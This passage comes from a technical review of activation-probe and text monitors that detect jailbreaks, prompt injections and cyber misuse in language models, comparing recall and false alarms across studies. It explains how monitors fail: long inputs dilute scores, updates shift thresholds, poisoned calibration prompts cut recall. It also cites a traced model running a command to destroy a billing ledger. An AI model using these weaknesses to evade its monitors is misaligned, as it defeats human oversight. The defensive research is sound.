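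Kramár and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first, MultiMax, takes each head's highest value of ⟨v, y_j⟩ over all tokens and sums these maxima. Extra harmless text cannot dilute a maximum, but each added token is another chance for an accidental high score. If one harmless token in ten million scored above the threshold, independently of the others, a 500-token prompt would cause a false alarm 0.005% of the time and a million-token prompt about 10% of the time.

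The second remedy computes the attention-weighted average within every window of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average. Each harmful token then shares the attention weight with at most nine others, and a single odd token has less effect. Kramár and colleagues chose this rolling attention probe for their further experiments. The table gives the share of attacks that each classifier missed and the share of long harmless prompts that it flagged.

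| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 70.48% | 0.5% |
| Linear, moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 5.41% | 2.95% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 2.40% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 15.31% | 0.4% | 30.50% | 5.17% | 7.76% |
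| Rolling attention | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 2.41% | 1.23% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 3.33% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 8.74% | 0.7% |

Training on long prompts also solves the problem, but Kramár and colleagues found that it multiplied the cost of training by 22, because the activations for so many tokens don't fit in accelerator memory. The rolling attention probe gets most of the benefit when trained only on short prompts.

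No classifier in the table is best on every measure. The moving average detected attacks very well, including those that unfold over several turns, but it also flagged 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity. The rolling attention probe missed a quarter of multi-turn attacks even though its training data included such conversations. In these attacks, the user starts with innocent or ambiguous questions and escalates. A ten-token window should be weakest here because the evidence is spread over the conversation.

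To rank the classifiers, Kramár and colleagues combined all the error rates into a single weighted figure, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack because attacks are rare. By this measure, the error was 6.18% for the linear probe with a mean, 2.64% for the rolling attention probe, 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They write that one variant of the rolling probe outperforms all the language models, but their results put that variant at 2.50% and the error bars are wide, so "comparable", the word they use elsewhere, is fairer.

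The probe's design affected its error much more than the random starting point of its training did. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the run with the lowest error on validation data, a set reserved for such choices. Picking the best run instead of a typical one usually reduced the error by 0.3 percentage points, while switching from the averaged linear probe to the best design reduced it by 3.9 points.

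### Labels on parts of a conversation

The Gemini probes classify prompts. In agentic work, where a model carries out a long task by running commands and using other tools, a monitor must also classify the model's actions. A single label for a whole session describes it poorly if, for example, the user asks for ten harmless steps and one harmful one, and the model refuses the harmful step but continues with the rest.

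An attention probe that averages over the entire conversation so far can keep its score high after one flagrant request, even during the harmless replies that follow. OpenAI's probe partly addresses this with decay, which makes older tokens count for less. *Training activation classifiers for safety and alignment* (Makelov et al., November 2026) describes the probe, and Alfano and colleagues summarise its design as an MLP followed by attention with decay, trained on one label per turn.

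ICP divides conversations more finely. Alfano and colleagues had a language model split each session into chunks, each containing a distinct request, action or explanation. For each chunk, a language-model judge then answered questions about Reflection AI's cyber policy, following a fixed graph. Where its answer was uncertain, it moved to more specific questions or followed both branches. A chunk received a label only if every branch the judge reached gave the same verdict. Unlabelled chunks stayed in the training data as context but did not contribute directly to the loss.

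The resulting training set has 52,387 conversations and 1,041,072 labelled chunks, 233,735 of them harmful. Just over half of the conversations come from deployment. Most of the rest come from automated red teaming, in which one language model tries to get another to do something harmful. The median conversation is 18,600 tokens long.

ICP itself is small. For each token it takes the 5,120 numbers that enter one layer of Beam, normalises them, and reduces them to 64 features. A recurrent unit called a minGRU then updates a memory of 128 numbers:

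m_t = (1 − g_t) · m_(t−1) + g_t · c_t

Here m_t is the memory after token t, c_t is the new content computed from the token's features, and the gate g_t, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old memory the new content replaces. Each of the memory's 128 numbers has its own gate. A linear probe applied to the memory gives the score. The whole probe has 349,697 parameters, about 94% of them in the step from 5,120 numbers to 64.

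The moving average described earlier is a special case in which the gate is always one half and the content is a single score. A minGRU learns gates that depend on the token, so it can retain a statement of intent for thousands of tokens and overwrite it when the topic changes. Its computation per token stays the same regardless of the conversation's length.

| Probe | Processing of each token | How it combines tokens | What each label covers |
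|---|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* | Linear | Rolling mean or moving average | Turn |
| Gemini (Kramár and colleagues) | MLP | Attention in windows, then maximum | Whole input |
| OpenAI (Makelov and colleagues) | MLP | Attention with decay | Turn |
| ICP (Alfano and colleagues) | MLP | Recurrent memory | Chunk |

Alfano and colleagues trained three pairs of minGRU probes to test whether finer labels help. The probes in each pair differed only in their labels: one had chunk labels, and the other had a single label for each trace, the full record of a session. They measured accuracy with a partial AUC, which counts only false-positive rates up to 10% and is scaled so that chance is 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. In one pair, chunk labels raised the score from 0.641 to 0.900 for harmful requests and from 0.614 to 0.863 for harmful assistance, meaning harmful replies and actions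 by the model. Trace labels were slightly better for deciding whether a trace contained any harm (0.958 against 0.947). The other two pairs showed the same pattern.

The best labels therefore depend on what the company will do with an alert. Trace labels are good enough for choosing sessions to review afterwards. A company needs a probe trained on labels closer to chunk level if it wants to block one step and let the rest of the session continue.

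### ICP and a text monitor

Alfano and colleagues compared ICP with three language models that read the text, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. They set each monitor's thresholds so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless traces in the validation data. On new traces, ICP flagged 93.1% of the harmful chunks and Kimi K3 flagged 72.7%. With a limit of 1%, the figures fell to 65.0% and 27.7%.

The gap is much smaller for whole traces. ICP flagged at least one chunk in 94.1% of the harmful traces, and Kimi K3 did so in 92.6%. But Kimi K3 missed many individual harmful steps, especially those taken by the monitored model. Its recall was 84.9% on harmful requests and 67.5% on harmful assistance, compared with 94.7% and 92.4% for ICP.

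In one example that Alfano and colleagues selected, a user asks the model to overwrite a company's billing ledger with random bytes so that nobody can recover it, and presents this as a routine "offboarding" task. ICP flags both the request and the chunk containing the model's reasoning and the command that carries it out. Kimi K3 flags neither, perhaps because the request reads like ordinary system administration.

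Some of ICP's lead over Kimi K3 comes from how the comparison was set up. ICP flagged more harmless chunks at these thresholds, although its partial AUC, which accounts for this difference, was also higher (0.884 compared with 0.781). More importantly, the same procedure labelled the training and test data. ICP was trained on a million examples of how the judge separates legitimate security work from misuse, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one call per chunk. The judge made several calls per chunk. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that a probe can beat a single-call monitor without being better than the procedure that labelled its data.

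Results were more mixed on CyberSecEval, a benchmark from Meta that has different labels and contains single requests instead of long sessions. On 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless requests, ICP had the highest full AUC, at 0.962, but all three language models had a higher partial AUC. Partial AUC matters more for a monitor, which has to work at low false-positive rates. ICP's advantage may therefore be specific to long agentic sessions like those it was trained on.

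The comparison with other probes avoids this problem, because Alfano and colleagues trained them all on the same labels. For whole traces, the six designs had similar partial AUCs, from 0.930 to 0.951. For chunks, the four designs with either a recurrent memory or full attention over earlier tokens scored 0.871 to 0.884. An MLP that scored each token without any memory of its own reached 0.835, and attention with fixed queries, the kind used in the Gemini and OpenAI probes, reached 0.786. The fixed-query probe lacked Gemini's windows and OpenAI's decay, so its score is weak evidence about those companies' actual systems, but it suggests that averaging over all tokens so far is a poor way to locate harm.

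Learning to use memory also takes data. The minGRU did no better than the MLP with 10,000 labelled chunks and outperformed it only with more. ICP was still improving at a million chunks.

### Before, during and after the answer

A probe that reads every token can raise an alert at any point in a session. For each of the 2,828 harmful test traces, Alfano and colleagues compared the first chunk ICP flagged with the first chunk the judge labelled harmful.

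| First alert | Traces | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first harmful chunk | 279 | 10% |
| Within it | 1,586 | 56% |
| After it | 795 | 28% |
| Never | 168 | 6% |

In about two thirds of the traces, ICP raised an alert by the end of the first harmful chunk. Some of the 279 early alerts may be luck, because a false alarm on a harmless chunk counts as early if harm follows. But Alfano and colleagues read flagged chunks that the judge had labelled harmless, and many of those in harmful traces appeared to contain harm that the judge had missed.

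An alert within the first harmful chunk is early enough if the chunk is a request, because the model has not yet answered. If the chunk is an action, it can include both the model's reasoning and the command it leads to, so an alert during the reasoning can still stop the command. The 795 late alerts are a more serious problem, though the counts do not separate traces in which the model had already acted harmfully from those in which it had only received a harmful request.

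When a service streams text to a user, it can also hold back each token until its score is ready, as Alfano and colleagues did in their serving tests. This prevents the user from seeing the token that triggers the alert, but not earlier tokens, which had low scores when the service released them. A text monitor that judges completed chunks, as Kimi K3 did in the comparison, can give the same protection only if the service holds back the whole chunk.

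Some monitors classify an input before the model begins its answer. In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) describe a detector that uses only the activations at the last token of the input. It stores these activations for about 65,000 labelled inputs, both text and images. At each layer in a chosen range, it finds the k stored activations with the highest cosine similarity to those of the new input and computes the share that came from malicious inputs. The score is the average of these shares over the layers.

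The text version for Phi-3.5 uses k = 5, the first 16 of 32 layers, and a threshold of 0.65. If four of the five nearest neighbours were malicious at half of these layers and two of five at the other half, the score would be 0.6, and the input would pass.

This version flagged 0.5% of harmless text inputs but missed 39% of the text jailbreaks and 32% of the text prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override an application's instructions. GPT-4.1 Mini, given the same text, missed 7% of the jailbreaks and 1% of the prompt injections and flagged no harmless inputs. On images, the detector caught every attack but flagged 11% of harmless inputs, while GPT-4.1 Mini missed between a quarter and a third of the attacks.

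Results also depended on the underlying model. On one set of 140 injections rendered as images, the Phi-3.5 version caught all of them and the Gemma 3 version caught none. Azov and colleagues tried averaging activations over the whole input instead of using the last token, but for text this flagged more than 80% of harmless inputs in both models they tested.

SALLIE's labels mark whether an input is malicious, not whether the model will comply with it. To predict compliance, Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, made many random variants of each harmful prompt and measured each variant's success rate by sampling hundreds of answers to it. He then trained a linear probe on the activation at the last prompt token to predict the logarithm of that rate. On held-out data, the probe's predictions accounted for 69% of the variation.

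The probe predicts differences between variants of the same prompt. Biroli subtracted the average over a prompt's variants from both the activations and the success rates. A deployed monitor cannot do this because it has only one version of a prompt, so the result does not show that a monitor could compare the risk of two unrelated prompts. The success rates are also doubtful. When people checked answers from one of the main models without knowing the main automated judge's verdicts, they found only 14% of the answers it had flagged to be harmful. The probe may therefore mostly predict something other than real harm, such as whether the model engages with the request.

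Even so, what the probe predicts is already present before the first word of the answer, and it seems to form late in the network. In all five of Biroli's models, prediction worked best 80–95% of the way through the layers. In two of SALLIE's three models, the best layers for text were in the first half of the network. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but it fits the idea that a model represents what a request is about before it determines how to respond.

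### Harmful content or weakened training

In ICP's training data, a harmful request is labelled harmful even if Beam refuses it, and the refusal is labelled harmless. A harmful request should therefore set off an alert even when Beam responds exactly as it was trained to. The labels do not mark whether safety training has weakened, so a probe would learn to detect weakening only if doing so helped it identify harmful content.

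The way Alfano and colleagues collected activations for ICP limits how far it can help. They ran recorded conversations through Beam, including some in which a different model had written the replies. In those cases, Beam was processing harmful help that it did not write. None of Beam's own refusals had failed, so ICP has to recognise the harm from how Beam represents the text.

Other findings suggest that this kind of information does not depend on safety training. Kadali and Papalexakis's classifiers separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts in base models too, and Messenger found a strong harmfulness signal in a model that complied with 97% of harmful requests. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected individual neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons, used without any training on labelled examples,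 generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers. Their results also indicate that fine-tuning reuses neuron functions already present after pre-training.

In 2025, Anthropic reported that linear probes performed about as well as a separate text classifier 2% the size of the monitored model. If the probes had access to an internal sign that the model's training was failing, one might expect a small classifier without that access to perform much worse.

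In the Gemini test, adding standard jailbreaks to short attack requests reduced the share that the rolling attention probe missed from 8.58% to 2.41%, although its training data contained no jailbreak set. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text, missed about the same share with and without a jailbreak. So the probe responded to something that the jailbreak added. This could have been a sign of weakened refusal, the jailbreak's own wording, or just more tokens and hence more chances of a high score. The averaged linear probe's misses rose from 13.69% to 70.48% with jailbreaks, as one would expect if the added text diluted its scores.

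ICP may also partly measure refusal. To score a refusal low immediately after a harmful request, it has to distinguish refusing from complying, and it could use the refusal signal in Beam's activations or the words of the refusal equally well. Training the same probe on the base model's activations for the same conversations would help show which it uses. If recall hardly changed, post-training would be contributing little to what the probe measures.

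A probe that mainly measures content can catch misuse whether or not TuCo falls, but only the kinds of harm covered by its labels. ICP's labels follow a policy on cyber misuse. Alfano and colleagues expect that extending such probes to biological weapons will require new training data, a new policy and new tests.

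## False alarms

Most of the traffic that a deployed monitor screens is harmless, so even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor with 90% recall flags 90 of the harmful ones. If its false-positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. In general,

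correct flags / false flags = (recall / false-positive rate) × (harmful exchanges / harmless exchanges)

Here the first factor is 900 and the second is 1/9,999, which gives 0.09 correct flags for every false one.

This problem is easy to miss in test results because a far larger share of traces is harmful in test sets than in real traffic. In the test data for the Iris Cyber Probe (ICP), 45% of the traces are harmful. When its thresholds are set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation traces, about 93% of the test traces that ICP flags are harmful. If one trace in 10,000 were harmful, the same recall and false-positive rate would give 94 correct flags and about 54,000 false ones per million traces.

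A company can tolerate many false alarms if a flag only triggers a second check, but if a flag blocks the answer, even a false alarm rate of a fraction of a percent can be too high. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that an earlier Anthropic system refused 0.38% of production traffic, which limited its use. The newer system refused 0.05%.

### What AUC leaves out

AUC averages a monitor's recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, but a deployed monitor has to work at the very bottom of that range. To see how much this matters, take an invented monitor whose scores follow a normal distribution for both harmless prompts and attacks, with the same spread. Let d be the distance between the two averages and z the distance from the harmless average up to the threshold, both in standard deviations. Then

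AUC = Φ(d/√2)

recall = Φ(d − z)

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations above its average. An AUC of 0.87 corresponds to d = 1.59. The last two columns again assume 100 attacks in a million exchanges.

| False-positive rate | z | Recall | Correct flags | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 48% | 48 | 50,000 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 23% | 23 | 10,000 |
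| 0.1% | 3.09 | 7% | 7 | 1,000 |

To reach 90% recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this monitor would need an AUC of 0.999.

The table is an illustration, not a result for the tuning contribution (TuCo), although two of TuCo's published AUCs for successful jailbreaks happen to be 0.87. At the same AUC, a different score distribution can give very different recall. A monitor that scored 74% of attacks above every harmless prompt and ranked the rest at random would also have an AUC of 0.87, but it would catch 74% of attacks with almost no false alarms. The published AUCs therefore don't determine whether TuCo would be useful at a low false-positive rate.

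Real probes can also lose most of their recall at low false-positive rates. Anthropic trained probes to detect when a model with a planted backdoor was about to misbehave. The probes had AUCs of about 0.97 to 0.99, but one probe's recall fell from 96.8% at a false-positive rate of 5% to 89.5% at 1% and 25.6% at 0.1%.

Measuring a low false-positive rate takes a lot of harmless data. Alfano and colleagues ran one text classifier on 3,217 harmless coding sessions, and it flagged none. But the 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate extends to 0.12%, which would mean 1,200 false alarms per million harmless sessions.

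### Tokens, chunks, sessions and users

A false-positive rate also depends on whether it is measured per token, chunk, session or user. ICP scores every token, and a single high score flags the chunk and the session that contain it. Suppose each harmless chunk has a 0.1% chance of a false flag, independently of the others. A session of 20 chunks then has a 2% chance of at least one false flag, and a user with 50 such sessions has a 63% chance.

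In practice, false alarms cluster in sessions that resemble misuse. Most users therefore see fewer of them than this calculation suggests, while someone who works in computer security may see them repeatedly.

Alfano and colleagues set ICP's thresholds based on the share of traces falsely flagged, because one false flag can interrupt an entire session. They first chose separate thresholds for requests and for the model's assistance, then moved both by the same amount until ICP flagged at most 1% or 5% of harmless validation traces. They used the same thresholds on all other data.

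| Harmless cases | Flagged at the 1% setting | Flagged at the 5% setting |
|---|---|---|
| All test traces | 0.98% | 5.44% |
| Test traces from automated red teaming | 0.21% | 2.48% |
| Test traces from deployment | 1.32% | 6.93% |
| Test traces from Handshake, a data vendor | 3.61% | 9.64% |
| Test traces from Gray Swan, a red-teaming company | 1.75% | 19.30% |
| Chunks in all test traces | 1.59% | 10.83% |
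| Ordinary coding sessions | 0.09% | 0.56% |

At the 5% setting, the false-alarm rate is about twice as high for chunks as for traces, even though a single flagged chunk is enough to flag a trace. This is because harmful traces also contain harmless chunks, and ICP flagged 21.0% of those, compared with 0.80% of the chunks in traces without any harm. These figures imply that about 96% of the chunk-level false alarms came from harmful traces.

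Some of the apparent false alarms were probably correct, since the judge seems to have missed some of the harm in these traces. The others would be a nuisance mainly for a company that wanted to block single steps and let the rest of a harmful session continue.

The clustering also appears in the figures, which imply that a harmless trace had about 13 chunks on average. If false flags fell on chunks independently at a rate of 0.80%, about 10% of harmless traces would contain at least one. Only 5.44% did, and those traces had an average of about two flagged chunks each.

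The false alarm rate for Gray Swan's traces is very uncertain, with a standard error of 8.57 percentage points. The published percentages are consistent with 11 flagged traces out of 57. Still, harmless traces from a company that specialises in attacking AI models may well look more like attacks than ordinary work does.

The coding sessions come from SWE-chat, a collection of real users' conversations with coding agents. Some are more than a million tokens long, which gives a probe many chances to raise a false alarm. At the 5% setting, ICP still flagged only about 18 of the 3,217 sessions (roughly 0.6%). The MLP without memory flagged 0.65%, and the probe with fixed-query attention flagged 1.62%. The three text classifiers flagged at most 0.09%, but the comparison is not exact because they judged whole sessions with their own thresholds.

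For a service used mainly for coding, the false-positive rates on SWE-chat are more informative than those on the test traces. At the 1% setting, ICP's recall on harmful test traces was 80.2% and its false-positive rate on SWE-chat was 0.09%. At those rates, if 100 of a million sessions were harmful, ICP would raise 80 correct flags and about 900 false ones. The 5% setting would raise 94 correct flags and about 5,600 false ones. The 1% setting looks better for most purposes, but about eleven of every twelve of its flags would still be false.

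### Isolated requests

Text classifiers do better than ICP on isolated requests when the false-positive rate must be low, as their higher partial AUCs on CyberSecEval indicate. The table also shows the results at the thresholds Alfano and colleagues chose on the validation traces.

| Monitor | AUC | Partial AUC | Recall at the 1% setting | Harmless flagged at the 1% setting | Recall at the 5% setting | Harmless flagged at the 5% setting |
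|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICP | 0.962 | 0.867 | 67.6% | 2.00% | 78.7% | 5.73% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.957 | 0.889 | 62.2% | 0.27% | 76.7% | 3.33% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.948 | 0.877 | 57.6% | 0.13% | 75.5% | 2.93% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.893 | 52.7% | 0.13% | 74.8% | 2.27% |

At the 1% setting, ICP caught about 5 percentage points more of the harmful requests than GLM-5.3 Flash did, but it flagged 15 of the 750 harmless requests, while GLM-5.3 Flash flagged 2. If only one request in 10,000 were harmful, ICP would raise about 300 false alarms for every correct one, and GLM-5.3 Flash would raise about 40. The counts are too small for these ratios to be precise, but the difference is large.

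This test is harder than ordinary traffic would be because its harmless requests come from a set designed to measure false refusals. They concern cybersecurity and can easily look like requests for an attack.

### Harmless prompts with alarming words

Other detectors have similar trouble with harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a request for a bomb-shaped cake or a shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested seven jailbreak detectors in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of ordinary harmless prompts, then tested it on prompts of this kind from the OR-Bench benchmark and on jailbreaks made with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG).

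They also repeated the test after adding prompts from OR-Bench, labelled harmless, to each detector's training data. The last two columns give those results.

| Detector | What it uses | Jailbreaks flagged | Ordinary prompts flagged | Alarming prompts flagged | Jailbreaks flagged after extra training | Alarming prompts flagged after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfDefend | A second language model | 99% | 4% | 55% | 99% | 26% |
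| HSF | Activations in the last layer | 38% | 5% | 32% | 23% | 27% |
| GradCuff | Gradients | 90% | 5% | 12% | 85% | 8% |
| GradSafe | Gradients | 71% | 4% | 9% | 67% | 8% |
| HiddenDetect | Similarity to a refusal direction | 83% | 5% | 6% | 80% | 4% |
| SmoothLLM | Changes in the answer when the prompt changes slightly | 95% | 6% | 4% | 81% | 2% |
| SaP | Whether activations lie in a learned safe region | 73% | 4% | 3% | 41% | 1% |

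Zhang and colleagues conclude that most detectors raise far more false alarms on alarming prompts than on ordinary ones. That is true of SelfDefend and HSF, and to a lesser degree of the two detectors that use gradients. HiddenDetect's false alarm rate hardly changed, and SmoothLLM and SaP flagged slightly fewer alarming prompts than ordinary ones. A detector that reads text did worst, so the problem is not specific to detectors that read activations.

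After the extra training, all seven detectors raised fewer false alarms on harmless prompts that sound alarming, but six of them also had lower recall. Part of this loss came from some detectors becoming less likely to flag any prompt, since they also flagged fewer ordinary prompts. This cannot explain why SaP's recall fell from 73% to 41%, because SaP flagged 4% of ordinary prompts both before and after the training.

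Zhang and colleagues propose a detector of their own, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), which looks at how a prompt's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer:

1. Store the last-token activations of 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts at every layer.
2. For a new prompt, sort the 1,600 stored prompts at each layer by their distance from it.
3. Find the ten nearest harmless prompts and average their positions in that order.
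4. Collect the averages from all layers and measure how unusual the list is compared with the lists for harmless prompts.

If the ten nearest prompts at a layer are all harmless, their average position is 5.5, the lowest possible value. If the 20 nearest prompts are malicious and the next ten are harmless, the average position of those ten is 25.5. Zhang and colleagues expect harmless prompts to have low values at every layer, and jailbreaks to be near malicious prompts at some layers and near harmless ones at others.

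MTK flagged 95% of the jailbreaks, 5% of ordinary prompts and 2% of harmless but alarming ones. However, 200 of its 800 harmless reference prompts are alarming prompts from OR-Bench, the same benchmark that supplied the test prompts, so a new prompt in that style is likely to have harmless neighbours. The fair comparison is with the detectors after their extra training, and MTK still has the best combination of results. It may do worse on alarming prompts from other sources.

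Developers can also build such cases into a probe's training data. For SingProbe, a set of probes for 29 open models, Ant Group used one model to write harmful prompts and another to write harmless prompts on the same topics and with similar vocabulary. *SingProbe Technical Report (2026)* explains that these pairs discourage the probe from relying on particular words. The training data also pairs harmful prompts with refusals and safe answers, so that the probe cannot judge an answer by the request alone.

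A probe that scores an answer as it is generated can also raise a false alarm on a harmless opening, because harmful and harmless answers often begin alike. SingProbe's training weights tokens by their current scores, much as ICP's does. In a harmful answer, the later harmful tokens get most of the weight, so the opening contributes little. In a harmless answer, no harmful tokens outweigh the opening, and training lowers its score.

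A TuCo monitor would raise false alarms on harmless requests in rare languages and on ordinary web text, because both tend to have low TuCo.

### Why an update moves the false-positive rate

Developers fit a probe and its threshold to one version of a model. When they update the model, its activations change, and so do the probe's scores. If every score moves by the same amount, the ranking of prompts and the AUC stay the same, but a different share of harmless prompts scores above the old threshold.

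Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update adds 1 to every score, the same threshold flags 9.2% of harmless prompts. If the update subtracts 1 instead, the threshold flags only 0.04%, but recall also falls. A wider spread also increases false alarms. If the average stays at 0 but the standard deviation rises to 1.25, the threshold flags 3.1%.

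Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested probes on 16 updates between publicly released models with up to 9 billion parameters. They tested two of the updates on two datasets each and the rest on one, for 18 tests in total. In each test, they trained a linear probe on the older model to separate harmful from harmless prompts and set its threshold to flag 1% of the harmless ones. They then applied the unchanged probe and threshold to the newer model.

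After the update, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests, fell by at least half in one, and stayed between those limits in seven. The AUC never changed by more than 0.0058. The table gives the new false-positive rate as a multiple of the old one for five of the tests.

| Update | Change in false-positive rate | Recall before and after | AUC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to Instruct | × 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
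| OLMo 2 7B, base to first post-training stage | × 5.9 | 71.0%, 89.8% | 0.973, 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B base to Llama 3.1 8B base | × 3.2 | 42.0%, 57.0% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| OLMo 2 7B, first to second post-training stage | × 1.05 | 82.9%, 83.7% | 0.986, 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | × 0.055 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |

In the first row, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The multiple is higher than 15 because it averages the ratios from many random splits of the data.) Recall also doubled, so the probe was still detecting harm, but it flagged far too much at its threshold. The failure in the last row is more dangerous because recall fell by half while false alarms nearly disappeared, so users would have had less reason to complain.

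Most of the large changes occurred when the update turned a base model into an instruction-tuned one. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine tests in the first part of the study, compared with two of nine in the second part, which mostly covered updates to models that were already post-trained. But the two parts also formatted prompts differently, so Shire and Kim do not attribute the difference to the type of update.

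Updating a model can also make a probe flag more safe prompts that sound unsafe. After the update from the base model of Mistral 7B to Instruct, a probe at a middle layer flagged 48.0% of 250 such prompts, compared with 5.3% before.

To compare kinds of training more directly, Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B v0.1 on different datasets with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights. The false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target after 25 steps on general instructions, and 21 times its target after 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The activations of harmless prompts had moved slightly in the direction that the probe associated with harm.

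Each dataset had only one training run, but the result suggests that safety training itself can disrupt a monitor for harmful content. TuCo could have the same problem, because each new round of post-training changes the component TuCo measures.

### Detecting and correcting the drift

A developer can detect such changes without labelling any new data. Shire and Kim kept the harmless prompts that had set the threshold and ran them through the updated model. From the average μ and standard deviation σ of their scores before and after the update, they estimated the change in the false-positive rate at the old threshold T:

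G = [1 − Φ((T − μ_after)/σ_after)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ_before)/σ_before)]

Suppose T is 2.33, the average rises from 0 to 0.5, and the standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.2. The estimated false-positive rate then rises from 1% to 6.4%, so G is 6.4. The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer, the formula flagged 91.8% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and cleared 89.8% of the others. A check based on AUC flagged only 1.9% of the cases in which the rate had changed that much. Counting how many stored prompts scored above the old threshold worked about as well as the formula, flagging 93.6% of those cases and clearing 88.6% of the others.

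The simplest repair is to choose a new threshold that flags 1% of the same stored prompts on the updated model. In the nine tests where Shire and Kim tried this, the false-positive rate on other harmless prompts returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The new threshold does not necessarily restore recall. When Mistral 7B was updated from base to Instruct, recall fell from 39.6% before the update to 35.1% with the new threshold.

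The stored prompts also have to be secure. If there are 1,000, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies near the tenth-highest score. If someone replaces ten of them with very high-scoring harmful prompts, recalculating the threshold puts it above every harmless prompt's score, and recall falls below 2%.

### When the ranking changes too

Some updates also damage a probe's ability to rank prompts. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B for four tasks and tested them after 12 kinds of update. The tests also covered different layers and training samples, for a total of 2,520. Some updates were quantisations, which store a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. The others were fine-tunes with LoRA, or with QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a quantised model.

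Quantisation rarely lowered AUC by much. AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 1.9% of the quantisation tests, compared with 43% of the LoRA tests and 54% of the QLoRA tests. It fell below 0.70 in none of the 840 quantisation tests, but did so in 13.75% of the tests with LoRA or QLoRA fine-tuning.

The damage also depended on what the probe was meant to detect. The table gives median changes over all updates, including the quantisations, which were mostly harmless.

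| Probe's task | Share of tests where AUC fell by at least 0.05 | Median change in AUC | Median change in recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57.1% | −0.089 | −6.7 points |
| Harmful requests | 35.9% | −0.024 | −10.0 points |
| High-stakes situations | 21.0% | −0.014 | −11.7 points |
| Unsafe requests compared with safe ones that sound unsafe | 7.9% | −0.005 | −3.3 points |

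The probe for high-stakes situations lost the most recall at a 1% false-positive rate, although its median AUC fell by only 0.014. A developer who tracked only AUC would have underestimated the loss of recall.

In most cases, the information was still in the activations, but the old probe no longer decoded it correctly. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUC in the 42 cases that Duan checked.

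Retraining needs labelled examples, so Duan also tried realignment, a repair that doesn't need them. It runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix A that maps the new activations back towards the old ones. The probe then reads A · h instead of the new activation h. In 216 tests, 111 probes needed repair, and realignment repaired all of them. The standard was lenient, since a repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUC or raised the AUC above 0.70.

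A realigned probe may still have the wrong false-positive rate. Shire and Kim tried two ways of fitting the matrix in 27 tests, nine of them on models they had fine-tuned themselves, and kept the old threshold. The false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests with ridge regression, and in 13 with a method that allows only rotations and reflections. A developer who realigns a probe should therefore measure the false-positive rate again and set a new threshold if necessary.

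Fine-tuning damaged the ranking much more in Duan's tests than in Shire and Kim's. The median change in AUC was −0.037 for LoRA in Duan's tests and about −0.009 in Shire and Kim's fine-tunes. The reason is unclear, but the models, tasks and training data differed. Duan's probes also read only the last token of a prompt, while Shire and Kim's averaged over many tokens.

Shire and Kim describe a concurrent study of OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 8B that also found that rankings survived post-training better than thresholds did. In that study, setting a new threshold on harmless prompts restored the false-positive rate only when those prompts came from the same population as the ones used to set the original one. ICP's results suggest how large the error could be, since the same thresholds flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions and 6.93% of harmless deployment traces. If a developer lowered the thresholds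 until ICP flagged 5% of ordinary coding sessions, it would flag considerably more than 6.93% of those deployment traces.

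## Attackers who adapt to the monitor

Model updates change a monitor's scores by accident, but an attacker who knows of the monitor keeps changing the input until the score falls below the threshold. Recall on existing attacks is a poor guide to how long this takes, so what the attacker is allowed to know during a test matters.

| Test | What the attacker has |
|---|---|
| Replay | Nothing. Researchers run recorded attacks past a monitor that the attacker never met |
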